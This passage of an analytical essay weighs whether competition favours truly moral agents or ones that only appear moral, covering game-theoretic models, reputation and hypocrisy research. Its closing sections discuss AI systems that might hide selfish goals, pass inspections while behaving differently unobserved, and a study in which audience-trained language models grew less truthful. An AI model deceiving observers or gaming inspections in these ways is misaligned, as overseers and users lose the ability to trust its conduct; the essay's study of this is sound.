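To keep player 1 honest, the partnership would have to be worth at least *c*₂ to her if she looked every time, but only as much as the average temptation if she didn't look. On these figures, leaving the envelope sealed makes cooperation possible when the high temptation is between 10 and 82. Below 10, player 1 would cooperate whatever she found, so her partner needn't care whether she looks. Hoffman and colleagues say this is why we don't mind a calculating business partner if the partnership is worth much more to him than he would gain by cheating us. Above 82, even the average temptation is worth more than the partnership.

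Hoffman and colleagues also let the strategies evolve from many random starting mixtures, with more successful strategies spreading. When the condition held, some of these populations settled on cooperation without looking, while others ended up with players who always defected and partners who nearly always left. Players who cooperate without looking do not have to understand the strategy. They may feel that it is wrong to count the cost, just as many people feel that it is wrong to keep track of favours between close friends.

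Repeated dealings aren't essential either. In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (2015), player 2 sees whether player 1 has looked and then decides whether to deal with her. With no future partnership to protect, player 1 cooperates without looking only if cooperation is better for her on average.

Hoffman and colleagues think their model shows that authentic altruism is possible, because people who think only about the benefits to others earn more trust. But player 1 doesn't have to be an altruist. If she accidentally learned that the temptation was 30, without her partner knowing, she would take the 30, whereas a committed agent might still cooperate. The game explains why people can benefit from not thinking about what they could gain by betraying someone. They can avoid thinking about it because they care about their partner, or because they strongly dislike calculating.

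### Looking without seeming to look

The model depends on the assumption that nobody can look at the cost while appearing not to. Hoffman and colleagues defend it by pointing out that people who deliberate take longer to answer, have wider pupils and faster heartbeats, and sometimes blush or stammer. They may also have to ask questions to find out the cost.

If player 1 could always look unseen, she would earn 1 in each round until the high temptation came, and then take 30. Allowing for the chance that the partnership ends first, she would earn an average of (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 20.5, twice as much as she gets by never looking. The advantage shrinks if her partner notices some of her looks and leaves when he does, and on these figures it disappears when he notices about one look in four.

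A friend who asks for help face to face might well notice one hesitation in four, but one who asks by letter would notice hardly any, because the other person can spend an evening weighing what she would have to give up and then write back that of course she will help. So the same person may be able to calculate unnoticed when asked by letter but risk being caught when asked in person.

Hoffman and colleagues think love works in a similar way, because people in love ignore other potential partners and don't keep reconsidering the relationship. Frank had argued that love visibly binds people to their partners. Critics replied that people could evolve to be in love and still leave later. The envelope game avoids this objection because it doesn't require people to be bound in advance. Another objection to it is that people might learn to display love while still considering alternatives. Hoffman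 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet ruled this out.

### Uncalculating help as a signal

*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people try to impress others by cooperating without calculating the cost. In one experiment, participants could check exactly how much cooperating would cost before they decided. In another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating ones were also more trustworthy.

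The evidence has since become weaker. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments, including one by Jordan and colleagues. For that experiment, they used 1,826 participants instead of the original 735, aiming for a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. They did not find the effect. They tested only one central result from each paper, so this doesn't refute everything Jordan and colleagues reported, but it would be unwise to rely on Jordan and colleagues' experiments alone.

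If people do calculate less when someone is watching, then some uncalculating help is a display. A Machiavellian agent that understands how bad it looks to ask what a favour will cost will stop asking in front of others. But observers can still learn something from uncalculating help if not asking is worse for pretenders than for sincere helpers. Suppose a favour costs $1 nine times out of ten and $11 the tenth time. Someone who would help whatever the cost spends $2 on average, whether or not she asks first. Someone who would rather help only when it costs $1 spends $0.90 on average if she asks first, so helping without asking costs her an extra $1.10 per favour.

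She will accept that if other people's trust is worth more than 1.1 to her. If trust is worth 5, both kinds of people help without checking, and an observer can't tell them apart. Economists call this a *pooling* equilibrium. If trust is worth only 0.5, the pretender checks and the committed person doesn't, so an observer can tell them apart, which is called a *separating* equilibrium. Helping without checking is therefore better evidence of commitment when the helper has little to gain from making a good impression. An employer learns very little about a job candidate's commitment from an offer to help without asking what it involves, because the candidate has a lot to gain from impressing the employer.

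Finding out how much a favor would require before agreeing to it doesn't prove bad character either. A man with three children to support should ask how much his brother wants to borrow before he agrees to lend it, and he may be weighing his obligation to his children against his obligation to his brother. Hoffman and colleagues similarly point out that we want politicians to think hard about how many people a war would kill, but not about whether it would get them re-elected.

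A quick decision is weaker evidence of good character than a decision not to look. Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments in which people who decided quickly were more cooperative, and a study in which readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitating. But the *Registered Replication Report* on one of the best-known experiments found no sign that hurrying people makes them cooperate. Participants who obeyed an instruction to decide quickly did contribute about 10 percentage points more than those who obeyed an instruction to wait, but this seems to be because different kinds of people obeyed each instruction. Observers can still learn from speed if generous people tend to answer faster, but not much once people know that a fast answer looks good, since anyone can say yes quickly to a request she was expecting.

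Even when uncalculating help is only a display, it gives the partner some protection. Someone who hasn't checked what she would lose by helping cannot choose to be selfish only when she would gain most from it. The protection lasts only as long as she stays ignorant. A friend who has always helped without weighing the sacrifice may learn, without asking, that the next favour will lose him his job. His partner then finds out whether he was generous or had just avoided thinking about what he might lose.

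Hoffman and colleagues describe a version of the envelope game in which player 1 can look to find out how likely she is to meet her partner again. This version better captures the difference between committed and Machiavellian agents. People who never check whether they will need someone's goodwill can be trusted even when they won't need it, whereas a Machiavellian agent has to check this or something like it. Observers rarely see anyone checking, but they sometimes learn afterwards what a person did when she thought nobody could repay her. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants cooperated more with people who had helped a third party when they thought they could not be repaid. Such help is better evidence of commitment than a friendly expression or quick agreement, because a person who expects no return has little reason to pretend.

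## False reputations and norms against hypocrisy

People learn much of what they know about strangers from others who have dealt with them. A good reputation can therefore bring someone help from many people she has never met, and a report of one selfish act can lose her the help of just as many. Whether committed agents do better than Machiavellian ones depends partly on whether these reports are true and on what people do to those who have misled them.

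### Gossip that nobody checks

In the donor game, giving earns more than refusing only when *q*, the probability that others know a player's record, exceeds *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. Gossip can raise *q* by spreading news of acts that few people saw, if the news is true. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) examines what happens when some people lie.

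The simulations contain 100 agents, each with its own opinion of whether every other agent is good or bad. When two agents meet, one decides whether to help the other. Between meetings, agents ask each other about third parties and adopt the answers. An agent may report honestly, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or say the opposite of what it believes. At least 80% of the agents start out honest, and a similar majority start out helping those they think are good.

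If μ is the probability that someone has the wrong opinion of a player, *q* is 1 − 2μ. If opinions are wrong half the time, they are no better than coin tosses, and *q* is zero. When the benefit of help is twice the cost, *q* must exceed one half, so cooperation fails if more than a quarter of opinions are wrong.

A few liars can produce that many errors. Suppose that everyone starts with the right opinion of Anna, but one person in ten always reports the opposite of what he believes. In each round, everyone asks a random person about Anna and adopts the answer. After one round 90% have the right opinion, after two 82%, after three 76% and after four 70%. Honest people spread many of these errors by repeating what liars have told them. Earlier researchers had found that enough rounds of gossip could correct occasional honest mistakes, but liars add new errors in every round.

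Számadó and colleagues tested four rules for judging donors. Under all four, a donor gets a good reputation by helping a good person and a bad reputation by failing to. The rules differ in how they rate a donor who meets a bad person. The table shows how often cooperation survived for 10,000 steps in the main simulations, with 1,700 runs per rule.

| Rule | Donor's reputation after meeting a bad person | Runs in which cooperation survived |
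|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good for refusing, bad for helping | 0 |
| Scoring | Good for helping, bad for punishing | 2 |
| Shunning | Bad in either case | 89 |
| Simple standing | Good in either case | 96 |

Even under the two best rules, cooperation survived in only about one run in twenty. Starting with 90% honest agents and 90% cooperators raised the number of runs in which it survived to only 105 and 107 under those rules.

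Agents in this model neither gain nor lose by what they report, so the share of liars drifts at random. By the end, the mix of honest and dishonest reporting looked random too. The simulations therefore show how fragile reputations are when nothing rewards honesty. In real life, people may gain by praising friends or smearing rivals, which would make matters worse, but they may also lose friends if they are caught.

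Számadó and colleagues accept that honesty could spread if speakers and listeners had common interests, if lying harmed the liar, or if listeners could check what they heard. They cite a model by Mayuko Nakamaru and Masakado Kawata in which people could lie about their own conduct. Cooperative strategies withstood liars when players dealt with each other often enough to compare rumours with experience. In the standard donor game, two players meet at most once, so checking is nearly impossible, and anyone who caught a liar would still have to convince others. The collapse is therefore more likely in a large, anonymous market than in a village.

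An agent that never helped anyone usually won these simulations. It was more like Glaucon's bungler, who is caught acting unjustly, than his perfectly unjust man, who seems just. When reputations carry no information about behavior, a Machiavellian agent has no reason to appear moral. It can profit from a good reputation only where most of what agents hear about each other is true.

### Cheating that goes unseen

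A record can also mislead because it leaves things out. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) models a population in which everyone normally watches each donor and privately judges what she does. The paper compares 4,096 strategies, each of which combines a rule for helping with a rule for judging others. The eight most successful stable strategies were the eight that earlier researchers had found. Under all of them, good people help good people and refuse bad ones, and a bad person can recover her good name by helping a good one.

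They then let some acts go unseen and introduced cheats, who follow one of the eight strategies but sometimes refuse to help when they should. An honest population can resist these cheats only if the probability of discovering a cheat exceeds *c*/*b*, the same threshold as for *q* in the donor game.

Once cheating is common, people must discover even more of it. For four of the eight strategies, if residents already cheat with probability *p*, the probability of discovery has to exceed

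*c*/[*b*(1 − *p*)]

to stop cheating from increasing. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2, it must exceed two thirds if residents cheat a quarter of the time. If they cheat half the time, even certain discovery is only enough to make a cheat break even. A good name is worth less when the people who ought to honour it often cheat, so there is less to lose by cheating too. In Frank's model cheats do worse as they become common, because cooperators start to check. Here nobody becomes more watchful, so cheating that gains a foothold can spread until nobody cooperates.

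These cheats refuse at random, but a Machiavellian agent, like the selective player in the donor game, would refuse only when it expected the refusal to stay hidden. A rate of discovery high enough to deter random cheating may not deter such an agent. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta mention the Yámana of Patagonia, who shared food even outside the family and punished those who did not. According to the ethnographic record, some Yámana still cheated when they were unlikely to be caught, for instance when the prey was easy to hide.

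### Why people dislike hypocrites

Someone who hides her selfish acts can keep a clean record, and by condemning the same acts in others she can seem better than people who have said nothing. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand tested whether people dislike hypocrites for gaining credit this way. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes their five studies.

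In the first study, 619 people read about a runner using banned drugs, a student cheating in an exam, an employee missing a team deadline and a member of a hiking club being unfaithful. In some versions, the character they later rated condemned the act, and in others a different character did. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the act, but only when they had no direct information about how that character behaved. They evidently used condemnation as a substitute for that information. In the second study, condemning an act improved a person's reputation more than saying "I don't do that."

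The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Participants read about someone who illegally downloaded music, and thought less of her if she had condemned the practice than if she had falsely denied doing it. This makes sense if condemnation earns more moral credit than denial, because the hypocrite has then received more undeserved credit than the liar.

The fourth study separated the effect of false credit from that of inconsistency. "Honest hypocrites" condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Their words and deeds conflicted as much as any other hypocrite's, yet participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. The fifth study tested whether any confession makes a person seem likeable by having hypocrites confess to something equally bad but unrelated. Participants did not forgive them, so a confession apparently helps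 only when it corrects the false impression.

Participants judged characters in short stories and had nothing at stake themselves. They also knew for certain who was guilty, which real observers rarely do. Still, the pattern suggests that people judge wrongdoers who falsely claim to be good more harshly than they would for the act alone.

In *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, Jordan and Sommers (2022) conclude that people sometimes, but not always, judge hypocrites more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers. In *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, a 2025 preprint with 962 participants, people blamed someone more for harming the environment if she had spoken up for climate protection than if she had said nothing. The difference was smaller when the hypocrite was on the participant's own political side.

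### A penalty on false signals

In *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025), Jeffers and Schaefer argue that the social function of penalties for hypocrisy is to make moral talk believable. Two features of how people judge hypocrites support this view. Good words usually count in a person's favour, but an employer who denounces racism and then discriminates seems worse for having denounced it. People also condemn hypocrisy about matters they don't care about. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat may still object to a campaigner for veganism who eats it. Both reactions make sense if people want to be able to rely on what others say about themselves, but they are puzzling if people judge the words and the act separately.

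In their model, a vegan organisation is hiring. An applicant gains 1 if she gets the job and nothing otherwise. The employer gains 1 by hiring a sincere vegan, nothing by hiring a meat-eater, and *a* by hiring nobody, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. He cannot see what applicants really believe. Let *s* be the share of applicants who are sincere.

If applicants lose nothing by lying, every applicant says that she is a vegan, so the employer learns nothing. Hiring gives him *s* on average, and he hires only if *s* is greater than *a*. Suppose that *a* is 0.6 and half the applicants are sincere. He hires nobody and earns 0.6, and the sincere vegans miss out on jobs that would have suited them because insincere applicants would make the same claim.

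Now suppose that making a false claim reduces an applicant's payoff by *c*. A meat-eater gains 1 − *c* by lying to an employer who will believe her, and nothing by telling the truth. If *c* is greater than 1, she tells the truth, so the employer can believe anyone who says she is a vegan. He earns 1 from the sincere half and 0.6 from the rest, or 0.8 on average. If *c* is less than 1, she gains by lying to a trusting employer, so he cannot fully distinguish the two types. If *c* is exactly 1, either result is possible.

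A smaller penalty can still do some good if the employer doesn't hire everyone who claims to be a vegan. Suppose the penalty *c* is 0.5 and he hires half of them. A meat-eater who lies then gains 0.5 on average and loses 0.5 to the penalty, so she does equally well by telling the truth. If a third of meat-eaters tell the truth, 60% of those claiming to be vegans are sincere, which is just enough to make hiring as good for the employer as leaving the job unfilled. He earns no more than before, but half the sincere vegans now get jobs.

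Hypocrites often escape notice, so *c* is an expected penalty. If people expose a hypocrite with probability *d* and then impose a punishment of size *K*, *c* equals *dK*, and lying leaves the hypocrite worse off on average when *K* is more than 1/*d*. If they expose one hypocrite in ten, the punishment has to be more than ten times as large as the benefit of the job. Dismissal alone cannot deter lying, because it takes away at most the benefit of 1 that the hypocrite gained. That may be why people dislike hypocrites more than others who have done the same thing, since only withdrawing undeserved credit would leave hypocrites better off on average.

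Jeffers and Schaefer point out that the same punishment deters some people and not others, because people differ in how much they care about blame. They also explain that a society would not raise the punishment without limit, because blaming people takes effort and can damage relationships. False accusations are another reason to limit it. If sincere vegans face a probability *f* of wrongful exposure and the punishment is *K*, they lose *fK* on average, and will stop applying as vegans if that is more than 1. To separate the sincere from the false, *K* must therefore lie between 1/*d* and 1/*f*. With *d* at 10% and *f* at 2%, any punishment between 10 and 50 works. No punishment separates them if accusers are as likely to pick on the sincere as on the false.

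People's public moral claims seem to carry some information about how they behave. Marginal Revolution's *Virtue signaling on Twitter* (2023) reports a study by Deivis Angeli, Matt Lowe and others of nearly 20,000 American academics. In a test of how they treated students, academics who tweeted about racial justice favoured minority students more than those who did not. The tweets were less informative when social pressure to post them was strong. Signalling theory would predict this, because more people without the commitment will make a claim when the reward for making it is larger. Most graduate students misjudged how informative the tweets were, and more underestimated it than overestimated it. People may therefore be too cynical about moral talk, at least of this kind.

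### Keeping one's word where it shows

In Jeffers and Schaefer's formal model, a meat-eater can lie about her diet or admit to it. She could also claim to be a vegan and then stop eating meat. They mention this possibility in their informal account, where would-be deceivers may outwardly follow principles they secretly loathe.

Suppose she would give up 0.4 of the job's value to keep eating meat. If the expected penalty for hypocrisy is more than 0.4, her best option is to give up meat, which leaves her with 0.6. Lying and continuing to eat it would leave her with less, and admitting that she likes meat would leave her with nothing. The employer still cannot tell her from a sincere vegan, but she now does what she said she would. The penalty is therefore useful to him if he cares about how employees behave, but it doesn't help him identify people who would refuse meat after leaving the job.

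She may not need to give up meat. If the punishment for being exposed is 10, eating a steak at lunch with a 20% chance of exposure loses her 2 on average, while eating one at home with a one-in-a-thousand chance loses her 0.01. She will therefore be a strict vegan at the office and eat what she likes at home. A higher chance of exposure at home would change that, but a general dislike of hypocrites does not by itself make exposure there more likely.

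### Strict principles, flexible ones and silence

An honest person can avoid hypocrisy by claiming no more than she practises, but others may think less of her for it. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants, using stories and games played for money. Some communicators said "It is never okay to lie" and others said "It is sometimes okay to lie." Both groups then told equivalent lies. Participants often judged the second group more harshly, although only the first were hypocrites. In the first five studies, the difference in moral ratings was between 0.34 and 0.71 standard deviations.

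Very few participants themselves believed that lying is always wrong. Participants still seem to have treated saying so as evidence of future honesty, even after the speaker had lied. People who took a flexible view also fared worse than people who took no view. Others, including American government officials, expected people with flexible views to fare worse, so people have a reason to profess stricter standards than they hold.

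This fits with how people forgave honest hypocrites, who admitted falling short of the standard but did not relax it. Observers appear to accept "I lie sometimes, and it's wrong" more readily than "I lie sometimes, and it's sometimes right." Huppert and colleagues cite related experiments in which people preferred communicators who avoided finding out whether the truth would hurt someone. As in the envelope game, a person who stays open to exceptions seems likely to make too many.

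The preference for strict principles puts a committed agent at a disadvantage if she is also committed to being truthful about her views. She may believe, like most people, that it is right to lie to protect a friend from a violent husband. If she says so, people will trust her less, but denying it would mislead them about her principles. A Machiavellian agent with the same moral understanding can claim that he never lies and still lie when nobody will find out.

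### Suspicion and accusation

Good deeds can also make people suspicious. Raihani and Power (2021), in *No good deed goes unpunished*, review evidence that generous people are most likely to suffer for their generosity when others suspect a selfish motive or feel harmed by it. In games where players can pay to fine each other, a persistent minority fine the most cooperative players. In one experiment where groups could vote to expel members, they expelled the most generous as often as the worst free-riders.

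Suspicion of motives is often reasonable, because a person who advertises her good deeds may be doing them for recognition. But observers judge motives by rough signs. They give less credit to a donor with a personal connection to the cause, although someone whose mother died of cancer may be entirely sincere in giving to cancer research. They also rely on the emotion a helper shows, which benefits anyone who can display concern convincingly. People respond by playing down or hiding their good deeds, which may protect sincere people from suspicion but also removes the best evidence of their sincerity.

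Raihani and Power note that companies can sometimes avoid suspicion by admitting that a good deed is also good for business. Like the honest hypocrite, such a company gives up credit for pure motives and so cannot lose it later. A Machiavellian agent who admits to mixed motives at the start likewise keeps most of the benefit of his good deeds while reducing the penalty if people discover how little he cares.

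According to London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024), people are more likely to accuse their enemies of hypocrisy and defend their allies against the charge, partly because how similar two acts seem to them depends on who did them. Jeffers and Schaefer give the example of Al Gore, whose large house and air travel drew criticism mostly from commentators who had no objection to large houses or air travel. They think such attacks may deter others from making false claims, whatever the attackers intend.

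That depends on whether the attacks follow the evidence. In the model, partisan accusers raise *f* for sincere people with many enemies and lower *d* for hypocrites with many friends. An agent can then reduce the expected penalty by choosing its friends well, which takes social skill but no commitment. Jeffers and Schaefer suggest giving extra credit to people who expose hypocrisy on their own side. Such accusers lose by speaking up, so others have more reason to believe them.

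### How hypocrisy can sustain cooperation

Exposing hypocrites might reduce cooperation. People who imitate the successful can copy only what they think successful people do. Bodnar and Salathé (2013), in *The Social Maintenance of Cooperation through Hypocrisy*, argue that a rich hypocrite who claims to have cooperated leads others to cooperate.

They use a public goods game, in which players may pay into a pool that grows and then benefits the others whether or not they paid. Selfish players always earn more than cooperators. If everyone reports truthfully, players copy the selfish ones and cooperation disappears. If a share *h* of selfish players claim to have cooperated, the share of cooperators settles at

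*h*/(2 − *h*).

One way to derive the formula is to assume that players always copy someone who earned more and copy an equal earner half the time. Let *x* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator who meets a selfish player turns selfish only if that player is open about being selfish, so cooperators lose *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *h*). Two selfish players earn the same, so one copies the other half the time, and starts cooperating if the other claims to have cooperated. Cooperators therefore gain ½(1 − *x*)²*h*. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives the formula. A third of the population cooperates when half of selfish players are hypocrites, and 60% cooperates when three quarters are.

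Bodnar and Salathé tested this online with 414 adults, who played ten rounds in groups of up to 12. Participants chose between options labelled A and B without knowing that one was cooperative. After each round, they saw their own earnings and the earnings and choice of one other player. When that player had been selfish, the experimenters falsely showed the cooperative choice with a probability of 0, 25, 50 or 75%. Cooperation after ten rounds was close to the predicted levels of 0, 14, 33 and 60%, respectively.

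These cooperators acted as they did because the experimenters had misled them into thinking that cooperation paid, not because they were committed or Machiavellian. Outside the laboratory, people might notice that they grew poorer after they began to cooperate. The model also fixes the share of hypocrites, so it cannot explain where they come from.

The argument that selection favours Machiavellian agents has a gap, because their success spreads their way of living only if others can copy it. A child who inherits a hypocrite's temperament may become a hypocrite, and so may an assistant who watches one at work, but a distant admirer copies the public conduct. A hypocrite who hides his methods perfectly may grow rich and have only honest imitators. If people expose him without punishing him, they show those imitators that selfishness works.

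### Commitment, consistency or silence

The effect of a norm against hypocrisy depends on how severe the punishment is and how often it falls on the wrong person. Suppose other people's trust is worth 1 to an agent that professes a principle, and 0.5 to one that says nothing and does as it likes. Always following the principle reduces the agent's payoff by 0.3, including 0.2 from occasions when others may be watching. An agent that professes the principle but always ignores it has a 10% chance of exposure, compared with 1% for one that ignores it only in private. The last column adds a 2% chance of a false accusation for anyone who professes the principle.

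| Policy | Punishment of 8 | Punishment of 12 | Punishment of 12, with false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profess it and ignore it | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| Profess it and keep it where others may see | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Profess it and keep it throughout | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Say nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the milder punishment, the agent does best with the Machiavellian policy of keeping the principle only where others may see. Under the harsher one, it does better to keep the principle throughout, because even a small risk of exposure outweighs what the agent gains by breaking it in private. Once false accusations are possible, saying nothing is best. People who want to encourage commitment therefore gain more from accurate accusations than from harsh ones.

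Norms against hypocrisy select most directly for consistency between what people profess and what others can find out about them. They favour committed agents over Machiavellian ones only when private lapses are exposed often enough, or punished heavily enough, that the Machiavellian agent loses more than it saves by lapsing. Even then, a committed agent does no better than someone who keeps the same principle out of fear. The two will behave differently when neither has professed the principle at stake, because nobody can accuse them of hypocrisy for breaking it.

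## Competition among future agents

People forget things, blush, misjudge who is watching and need other people's help. Each of these limits affects how well a Machiavellian agent can do, and future agents may not share them. Some of those agents will be AI systems that compete to attract customers or to be copied by developers. Others will be people, companies and governments that take advice from AI. The argument that selection favours appearing moral might be stronger or weaker among such agents than among people today, and it would not apply if they stopped competing.

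### Whether competition will continue

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Agriculture may have spread this way. Early farmers had poorer diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Nobody at the time could have organised the whole world to reject farming.

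Assadi thinks that three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win but that nobody wants, rival powers could agree to avoid them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. If each of these has an even chance of appearing when the ones before it have not, the probability that none appears is 1/8. An evolutionary future is then at least that likely if competition would be unavoidable without them. AI could make such a future more likely, because digital minds that are easy to copy and modify could evolve quickly. It could also make it less likely, because AI systems that never age and keep fixed goals could enforce whatever future people chose.

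Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers by outnumbering them, not by seeming more trustworthy, so reputation plays no part in this argument. Competition selects for appearing moral only when winning depends on what others think of the competitors.

### Selfishness, patience and moral limits

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to produce selfish AI systems. Selection requires only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build many kinds, base new versions on old ones and copy what sells. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others, whatever the agent's intentions.

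Two of Hendrycks's examples concern reputation. A product that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. And an AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so he expects it to do better. Hume's knave reasons the same way, and both arguments rely on premise 5, because extra options help only an agent that can tell which are safe to use. Much of the rest of Hendrycks's argument, such as his claim that systems which gain more resources will spread, does not depend on reputation.

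A reply to Hendrycks, *the selfish machine*, accepts that markets weed out unsuccessful AI systems but rejects his inference that this favors selfish and deceptive ones. The three conditions for natural selection, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin, are only minimum requirements, and cases that meet them can still differ in, for example, how faithfully traits are copied or how sharply a small change affects success. The outcome also depends on which traits people reward, and dog breeders have mostly produced animals that are fond of people. But a breeder lives with her dogs, and dogs are bad at pretending, whereas a company that buys an AI system may see only a small part of what it does.

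Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a different reason to doubt that selection favours self-interest. His essay *Why might the future be good?* describes the pessimistic view that altruism exists only because it is "too hard for humans to maintain a believable sociopathic facade". On that view, agents who were better at pretending would not need altruism. Christiano replies that any agent that cares about the future has the same reasons to survive and gather resources. If a rival is filling the universe with copies of himself, someone who wants to fill it with happy people should expand too, rather than start by giving her resources away, and make people happy later.

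On this view, selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Suppose two investors start with the same amount, and one's wealth grows by 4% a year after spending while the other's grows by 2%. After 200 years, the first will be nearly 50 times as rich as the second, whatever she means to do with the money.

Christiano accepts that evolution has not worked like this so far, because animals rarely plan for distant goals and parents cannot reliably pass on their values. He expects both limits to matter less if agents can plan far ahead and build successors that share their values. One reader objected that such agents might arrive too late, or might be too inefficient to survive against cruder competitors. Christiano answered that he thought people would more likely than not manage the transition.

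In *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for cases in which agents with good values cannot copy a winning strategy. One is competition with a rival that values only growth, and so might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. That makes no sense for anyone who wants to use the galaxy. Good agents could bargain with a rival that also regretted the waste, so that both slowed down, but they can't do this with a rival that only wants to grow. They may also be at a disadvantage because they have vulnerable people to protect, or because they refuse to lie, cheat or steal. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, though he finds the power to impose those limits frightening too.

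Christiano's argument therefore applies better to some moral agents than to others. An agent committed to bringing about a good future can postpone its good deeds, but an agent committed to honesty can't postpone being honest, because lying now to gain resources already breaks its commitment. A patient altruist who deceives people for as long as that helps her win will behave just like a Machiavellian agent until the competition ends. Nobody else can know whether she will then do the good she intended, and she may not know either.

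### Which way the new conditions push

Carlsmith and Christiano focus mainly on competition for resources. The five premises become relevant again when winning also depends on trust. Premises 3 and 4 seem likely to hold for future agents. Language models already understand a lot about morality, even though their stated values are a poor guide to their choices. An agent that skips sacrifices nobody sees will usually save money, time or computing power. Premises 1, 2 and 5 depend more on how future agents differ from people.

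Calculation that takes fewer resources helps a Machiavellian agent somewhat, mainly because the agent can then examine a great many unsafe occasions to find the few that are safe.

An agent that only appears moral benefits from predicting observers well, because Sperber and Baumard's argument against cheating rests largely on how badly people judge who will find out. A person learns from the few times she is caught, whereas an AI system could learn from the reactions of millions of customers. But observers can use the same technology to predict what the agent will do, so the advantage may go to whichever side knows more about the other.

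An agent that communicates only in writing doesn't blush or stammer, so others lose some of the few signs that are hard to fake. This favours Machiavellian agents, and it favours cynical ones more than self-deceived ones.

Permanent records encourage good conduct. An old misdeed with a 2% chance of coming to light each year has a 45% chance of doing so within 30 years. An impatient agent may not care, but if Christiano is right that selection favours patience, the surviving agents will care about losing their reputation decades later. But records give no protection against misconduct that nobody records, and they can also preserve false accusations.

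If observers could inspect an agent's workings, they might see its commitment directly, and premise 2 would no longer hold. At present, developers mostly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well and so favours a motive only through the behaviour it produces. A system that wants a high score and one with some unrelated long-term goal may both do what the training rewards. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that systems that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on their motives. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives may change when it reflects on them.

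Good inspection would let developers keep the committed system and discard the others. But rejecting every system that fails an inspection selects for passing, and some systems may pass because inspectors overlook what is wrong with them. In Heller and Mohlin's terms, better inspection raises the effective cost of deception and better concealment lowers it. If both improve, the net effect is uncertain.

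A developer who copies a successful AI system also copies how it behaves when nobody is watching, whereas people who admire a hypocrite from a distance can imitate only what they see. Copying successful systems can therefore spread hidden selfishness as well as real morality.

However, copies may share a reputation. Suppose a selfish act gains 1 and exposure destroys a reputation worth 50. For one person, a one-in-a-million risk of exposure hardly matters. If a million copies each take that risk once, and a single exposure discredits them all, they gain 1 each but have a 63% chance of losing 50 each. An agent with many copies therefore has good reason to behave well even when the risk on each occasion seems negligible, provided observers know which agents are copies.

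Premise 1 fails for an agent so powerful that it doesn't need anyone's goodwill. If such an agent is Machiavellian, it has no further reason to behave well. Its good record is no evidence of what it will do next, because an agent committed to morality would have built the same record. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will have reason to return people's favours only while people have something to offer, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Powerful agents may still need one another, but then each will care only about its reputation among other powerful agents.

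### Language models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) already provides some evidence of what happens when an audience's approval decides what a model learns. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. For each task they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles, and kept another 1,024 for testing. Each model wrote competing messages about each item. Another language model, playing 20 people with different personalities, commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of this audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

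Training made the models slightly more persuasive. Models that had learned to predict comments beat the original models about 53% of the time in sales, 54% in elections and 55% on social media. El and Zou also tested the sales task on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

The models were instructed to be truthful, but training generally made them less truthful. GPT-4o judged their messages from before and after training, and the table shows the percentage of messages it flagged from the models that had learned to predict comments.

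| Problem in the messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

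Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts but fell in Llama's. Most of the other changes were small in absolute terms. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In another, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78.

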